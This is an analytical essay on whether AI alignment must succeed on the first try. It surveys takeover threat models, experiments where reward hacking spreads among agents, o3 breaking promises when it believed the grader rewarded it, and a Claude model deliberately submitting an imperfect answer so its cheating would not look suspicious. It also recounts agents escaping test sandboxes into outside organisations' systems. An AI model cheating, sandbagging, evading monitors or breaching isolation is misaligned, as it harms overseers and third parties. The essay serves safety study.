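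For this reason Carlsmith treated uncoordinated power-seeking over short and long periods separately. People are more likely to prevent a takeover that builds up slowly, because they have time to deal with each AI in turn. A takeover over a short period requires many AIs to act at nearly the same time, which would be unlikely unless something prompted them all. A war or natural disaster might do that by weakening the institutions that normally restrain AIs. One AI's attempt could also prompt others, if they thought it improved their chances or wanted a share of the gains.

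Carlsmith considered this short-period danger harder to eliminate than deliberate coordination, because AIs could respond to the same event without communicating. The danger doesn't require one project to be ahead, but it is more likely if many AIs share a design or training data and so react in the same way.

### How misbehaviour spreads between agents

Nobody has observed a revolt among powerful AIs, but researchers can study how smaller offences spread among existing ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model.

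Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report that it was faulty. An agent could also cheat, against its instructions, for example by writing a program that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then gave agents a file of their teammates' earlier work. The file marked a program as accepted if it had passed the tests, including the faulty test. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the programs, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

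In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. One agent in each network always cheated, and another 64 were always honest. Over three further rounds, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Most of the cheating neighbours had chosen to cheat rather than being assigned to, so part of the difference may reflect something else the agents had in common, such as a problem that was easy to cheat on.

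These results are a strong reason not to treat AI failures as independent. If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 cases. If one agent had a 7% chance and the other three each had a 94% chance of following an accepted cheat, all four would cheat about once in 17 cases. An engineer who had tested each agent only on its own would not know how often the whole team would fail.

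The results bear less directly on takeover. They support Carlsmith's point that AIs can fail together without planning to, and suggest that defeating the first AI's attempt might not stop other AIs from copying it. But an agent that cheats on a programming test risks almost nothing and gains no power. Agents often said they had cheated because the record showed the method was acceptable, and an AI that had just watched people shut down another AI for seeking power would be unlikely to conclude that seeking power was acceptable.

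The spread also depended on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% instead of 30%, and no agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In smaller experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated more often on a new problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

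Vaid's agents also cheated openly enough for reviewers to catch nearly all of them. If AIs misbehave this visibly before they become dangerous, people will see many failures before one they can't reverse. Some critics of the no-retries claim expect this.

### A last try instead of a first one

One critic argued in an online discussion that the phrase "first try" confuses two ideas. If it means the first AI with general abilities, the claim is probably wrong, because early systems will be too weak to overpower humanity and developers will have many attempts at aligning them. If it means the last system people build before they lose power, "last try" would be a better name. By then, people would have learned from all the earlier systems, and AI would be doing so much of the research that the try might hardly count as humanity's own.

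The critic also thought a weaker version of the claim was probably true, that people won't be able to abandon AI once it is in wide use. But the critic considered this equally true of electricity and the internet, and therefore no reason to expect a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky used "first try" to mean the first try at a dangerous level of ability, though "last try" is also a fair description if people fail. A mountaineer's fatal climb is the last of many, and may also be the first to a height from which nobody could survive a fall. Choosing between the names doesn't settle how well the earlier tries prepare people for the critical one.

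The dispute continued in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where one commenter argued that however smoothly AI improves, people have to cross from the book's "before" to its "after" using what they learned on the safe side. Another commenter quoted the book's online supplement, which compares this to testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, but he would have very different options if he controlled an army.

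The alignment researcher replied that AI companies would not jump from a mock town to a whole country. They would go through many generations of Bobs, which would first do an intern's work, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a real town and a province. To cause a disaster without warning, all of these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected to see increasingly large failures along the way, though people might explain them away. If things went badly, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

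A defender of the book asked whether the researcher thought AIs would ever be able to take over. The researcher was reluctant to treat many different models as a single opponent, but agreed that AIs would eventually be so embedded in infrastructure that, if they all turned malicious at once, they could cause almost unlimited damage, possibly including human extinction.

In that answer, the researcher concedes that smooth progress can lead to a critical point for AIs as a group, even if no single model ever reaches one. The researcher's optimism depended on detecting malice before that point and on AIs not all turning malicious together. Gradual deployment makes detection more likely, but Vaid's results make it harder to assume that AIs will fail one at a time.

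### Gradual transfer of power

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, went further in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He doubted that people would have only one try at aligning any particular system. He expected successive waves of AI to take on more and more of the world's work and decisions, while developers corrected each wave's faults in the next.

Barnett compared this with genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be healthier, stronger and more intelligent than everyone else, but nobody would create "the superhuman" on any particular day. Engineered people would gradually win better jobs, run more companies and governments, and own more of the world's wealth. At some point they could seize power by force if they all acted together, but Barnett thought they would more likely keep acquiring it by ordinary economic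 and political means.

This is a serious objection to the idea of one decisive launch. But Barnett accepted that engineered people could eventually stage a successful coup if they coordinated. Once they had that ability, everyone else's safety would depend on what they chose to do, which is how Carlsmith defined a critical point. Barnett's example therefore still includes a moment when a group first becomes strong enough to seize power, even though it has no single superhuman and no sudden takeover.

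Another commenter replied that there are two ways to reject the no-retries claim. One is to argue that people will always be able to contain a failure, so no try will ever be critical. The other is to argue that by the time there is a critical try, people will have enough knowledge, help from AI and good institutions to succeed. Barnett argued mainly for the first. He is right only if people keep the power to correct AIs throughout the transition, and a gradual transfer of control could take that power away.

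This could happen without anyone noticing. As an invented example, suppose people begin with all the power that matters, lose a tenth of what they still have each year, and need at least half of the total to force a major change on AIs that resist. After seven years their share falls to 48%, and they lose that ability. But they still hold more than a tenth of all power until the twenty-second year, so for about fifteen years they would appear to have a substantial role in running the world although they could no longer reverse its direction. In reality, people's power would not fall at a constant rate, and they might regain some of it.

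A third commenter similarly argued against Barnett that the point of no return might come long before any visible takeover, with nothing to signal that it had passed. The commenter noted that much of the stock market's value had come to depend on investment in AI, and that people were already using this as an argument against a ban, one that would have carried much less weight five years earlier.

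A reader of Carlsmith's analysis likewise warned that people might lose control before any AI or group of AIs could take over. Companies that let AIs make decisions without waiting for human approval might outcompete those that didn't, until people no longer had any meaningful say. The reader counted a process as critical even if people could stop it but wouldn't. Such a failure could remain technically reversible for years while becoming too expensive for any government or company to reverse.

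Like Collier, Barnett cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as evidence that developers can fix mistakes after release. Microsoft limited the length of Sydney's conversations within days, which did little harm to the company and almost none to anyone else. If a hospital system, a bank and their security provider all depended on the same AI, its developer might find a fault just as quickly but be unable to take the AI offline long enough to fix it.

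## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Microsoft could restrain Sydney because the chatbot had no way to resist. If AI improves gradually, developers will repair many such systems before any AI could take over. Whether alignment must still work on the first try then depends mostly on whether the fixes for these weaker systems also work on dangerous ones.

### Reasons to expect poor transfer

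In a later essay, Carlsmith called the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only in situations where people would survive its bad behaviour, but must then rely on it to behave well in situations where they would not. A shop owner can test whether a cashier steals small sums by leaving some in the till, but people could find out for certain whether an AI would take over the world only by giving it the chance.

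A weak AI provides little evidence about how a more capable one would act. Like Yudkowsky's AI trained on smiles, it has no reason to attempt what it can't achieve. Developers can fake an opportunity and see whether the AI takes it, but this works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real, and more capable AIs are better at noticing fakes.

Carlsmith added that safe tests become scarcer as AIs improve. An AI that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on any ordinary network, even for a test. Some conditions also can't be tested in advance. Nobody can show an AI convincing evidence of a cure for cancer before someone has found one, or run thousands of training tasks that each take many months.

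Repairs can also hide a fault without fixing it. For example, penalties for lying can teach a model to lie only when nobody checks. If developers reward a lie they failed to notice, they make lying more likely. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, he explained that training against scheming is hard because a scheming model can look the same as an honest one.

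### Reasons to expect lessons to carry over

Developers usually reuse data, training methods and written rules of conduct from earlier models, so each generation tends to resemble the last. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though OpenAI meant its rules to apply only up to three months ahead. Faults can persist in the same way as good behaviour.

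Carlsmith also thought that people can sometimes predict behaviour they have never been able to test. He was confident, for example, that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend had never had the chance. An AI has to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. And an AI that sometimes lies or cheats because its training was flawed would not necessarily kill everyone when it could.

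Researchers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than they can study a person. They can run the same model through thousands of versions of a situation, changing one detail at a time, and compare copies saved at different points in its training. Carlsmith thought such experiments could produce a real science of AI behaviour, especially if AIs did much of the work.

AIs could help with the repairs too. If developers got the first dangerous step right, they would have some evidence that their methods worked and a capable AI to help with the next step. The Claude agents that outdid Anthropic's human researchers are some evidence for this. But their method didn't work cleanly on full-size models, so in that case the lesson carried over only partly.

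### Catching and correcting misalignment

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is the clearest statement of a strategy based on correction. It argues that developers who can't solve alignment may still be able to catch and fix misalignment, as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutters.

Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. They might examine its internal activity, try to provoke bad behaviour, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Once the warning signs stopped, they would release the model and keep monitoring it. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment did not seem tractable.

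The strategy assumes that a fairly small number of attempts will produce a model that shows no warning signs in audits, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. People who expect lessons to carry over poorly mainly dispute the second assumption. Anthropic replies that a misaligned AI of roughly human ability would find it very hard to pass the audits. It would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its internal activity or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from a large number of fake ones, while people regularly checked its work. The argument is strong at that level of ability, and the essay claims little beyond it.

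The developers would also test the audits. One team would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past every check. If the team succeeded, the others would know what to fix, but they would learn less from a failure, because there are many ways to be misaligned and the team could try only a few.

Anthropic had already made a small correction of this kind. In evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by cheating on the tests for a piece of code. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training. This shows that developers can find and reduce such faults in a weak model, but not that the same evaluations would catch a model that was trying to pass them.

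Every failed attempt also makes the audits a little less trustworthy. A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes may end up with one that is good at passing. Suppose that each attempt produces a misaligned model with probability q, and that the audits miss 5% of misaligned models but never reject an aligned one. The chance that a model is misaligned even though it passed is

0.05q / (0.05q + 1 − q)

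If q is 0.5, this is about 5%, and the developer needs about two attempts on average. If q is 0.95, it is about 49%, and the developer needs about ten. A model that passes on the tenth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the second. Real developers would learn from each attempt and so reduce q, but they might also make the audits miss more than 5%. Anthropic thought that excellent and varied audits might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, while two or three audits might fail after a handful.

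The essay also predicts that both claims will weaken once AIs reason about safety much better than people do. Anthropic hopes that by then, AIs of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research. So the strategy relies on lessons carrying over in small steps up to roughly human level, and on trustworthy AIs working out how to go further. It also needs competitors and governments to allow developers enough time, since each new attempt might mean repeating an expensive part of training.

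### What o3 did when it believed its grader wanted something else

Audits can mislead if a model behaves well because it expects somebody to grade it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one run of reinforcement learning. In this form of training, an automated grader scores a model's answers and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

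A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what o3 believed. They trained two copies of the same version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding habit and users or developers who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model had nothing to imitate. The researchers then measured

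gap = (rate of the habit when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The tests began with minor habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the size of the trend varied. When the documents left out the grader and set users, developers and a fictional EU law against each other, o3's preferences changed much less, so it was becoming more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

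They then tested the model's honesty. They had it promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a programming task that it couldn't complete without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

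During training, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% among the copies of o3 that believed honesty would score well, but rose from 40% to 87% among those with the opposite belief. Someone who had tested only the first group might have concluded that training was making o3 more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a similar result on another test where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports for a regulator.

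This is direct evidence that good behaviour in one setting can fail to carry over to another. The researchers checked their method on models they trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a simple coding test, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On a model trained to cheat, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points.

But the public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. o3 also often wrote openly about its choice instead of hiding it. The researchers had found a way to expose a fault that ordinary tests would have missed, as the bumpers strategy requires.

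They expected the fault to be hard to remove. If a model gives the right answers for the wrong reason, the usual remedy is to add more varied training examples until the wrong reason no longer earns a high score. That may not work here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants can score as well as an aligned one on every example. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, mathematically models why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

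### Repairs across models

Some fixes have worked well in situations unlike those used in training. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, Højmark and colleagues note that the training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

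Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model after o3, deceived less often than o3. GPT-5 still sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. The lower rate suggests that some lessons from o3 had carried over.

The later record is less encouraging. In 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, even though developers had known about this kind of cheating for more than a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took different tests, so their results don't establish a trend, but they show that a problem can remain or come back in a more capable model. Anthropic may have done better with Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to copy its teammates' cheating in Vaid's experiments.

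During testing, Anthropic also found that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic's checks worked that time, but the episode shows that a model can make its cheating less obvious to avoid being caught, and nobody knows how many similar cases the researchers missed.

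### Models that recognise tests

A good score on a safety test is weaker evidence about a model that knows it is being tested. OpenAI found that, by the end of training focused on capabilities, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about who might be checking them that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model might also correctly recognise a test of whether it would refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that it would score best by always obeying. Such mistakes help researchers notice the reasoning, but they will probably become rarer as models improve.

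Models don't always write such thoughts down. Anthropic used a monitor to read Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The monitor gave developers information they could not have got from the model's words.

Models' recognition of tests makes low rates of deception less reassuring, including those for GPT-5 and the retrained o3, since some of the improvement may have happened only because the models suspected a test. Recognising a test is not in itself misbehaviour, and it does not settle whether lessons from weaker systems carry over.

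*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that occasionally reasoned about how its actions would influence later training. It sometimes considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future models. The researchers had not asked it to do this, and the tasks did not mention training.

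An AI with the wrong goals would need this kind of reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals unchanged. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The report shows a model using one of the abilities needed to defeat correction, but for a purpose it took to be good. That isn't evidence for or against lessons carrying over to stronger systems. Højmark and Newman guessed that the habit had developed from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning, and urged developers who find it in their own models to report it publicly. GLM-5.3 wrote the reasoning where researchers could read it, but a later model might not.

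### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious real failures came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Its models got around the isolation, broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

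After OpenAI disclosed this in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems. Claude had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the intrusions to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed them at the time.

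CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports on six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. In one run, Claude noticed that a computer it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to. Its restraint carried over to a situation its developers had not planned, but only after it had broken in.

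OpenAI then improved its monitoring and alerts, including checks on models' written reasoning. It also did more work on alignment during training and auditing, and centralised its incident response. Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. According to the OECD summary, the company also temporarily halted AI training, strengthened its security and reorganised.

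These failures were survivable, and the correction cycle worked much as Hanson would have expected. One company's disclosure led a rival to look for the same problem and find it. Yet many of the repairs changed the systems around the models rather than the models themselves. Stronger isolation protects against the next model only if that model can't get through it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardened test network.

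It is also difficult to tell whether the problem recurred. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported in August that the institute had seen agents from both companies take unauthorised actions in its tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. The report came too soon after the disclosures to show much about the repairs, but it does suggest that the behaviour was not limited to a few badly configured environments.

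A period without intrusions afterwards would not settle the question either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If that rate stayed the same, another 10,000 similar runs would have about a 65% chance of producing no intrusions. It would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one, and the developer would also have to notice it, which nobody did the first time.

Governments have reacted more slowly than the companies, which changed their procedures within weeks. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. It was preparing formal investigations in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but legal experts disputed whether the EU's AI law, which exempts research, covers incidents during internal tests. After four months, regulators were still deciding whether their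 rules applied.

### What extra time buys

Many people inside the AI companies wanted more time for such corrections. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

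Waiting before a model starts doing AI research makes sense because developers gain most from auditing it then. If the model is misaligned, it could pass its faults on to its successors or sabotage the work meant to find those faults.

But 90 days is a short wait. If a correction takes six weeks, as in the earlier illustration, a 60-day wait leaves time for one correction and a 90-day wait leaves time for two. If a misaligned model had a 5% chance of revealing its misalignment each month, a three-month wait would catch it about one time in seven. Claude's earliest intrusion happened in April and Anthropic did not find it until late July, so a 90-day wait that started on the day of the intrusion might have ended before anyone knew about it.

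The 90-day wait would be more useful if AI research sped up. At METR's rate of one doubling in task length every 131 days, the wait covers about two thirds of a doubling. If AI researchers made progress four times as fast, it would cover almost three. Without the wait, developers might be relying on a far more capable model before they had finished examining the model that built it.

People who doubt that these lessons carry over argue that extra time can't reveal a fault that appears only when an AI is able to overpower people. A model that behaves well because it is weak, or because it knows people are watching, would keep getting good scores if the same tests were repeated. Some add that tests can at most warn of danger, not show how to build a safe system.

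They are right about repeating the same tests. But researchers can also use the time to invent better ones, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed what o3 believed about its grader. They could build deliberately misaligned models of increasing ability, try to repair them, and record how often a repair that worked on one model also worked on the next. This would measure transfer directly, but only up to the most capable model they could safely test. Even if 20 repairs in a row carried over, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, and the step to a dangerous AI might be harder than the earlier ones.

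Extra time can help even if lessons from weaker systems transfer poorly, provided that people discover this early enough and decide not to build the next model. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends that developers change plans if they keep failing, and Amodei's proposal would let a government stop them if they didn't. Neither would help against an AI that passed every audit until it was strong enough to take over. Developers would then be as willing to proceed after ten years of testing as after 90 days.
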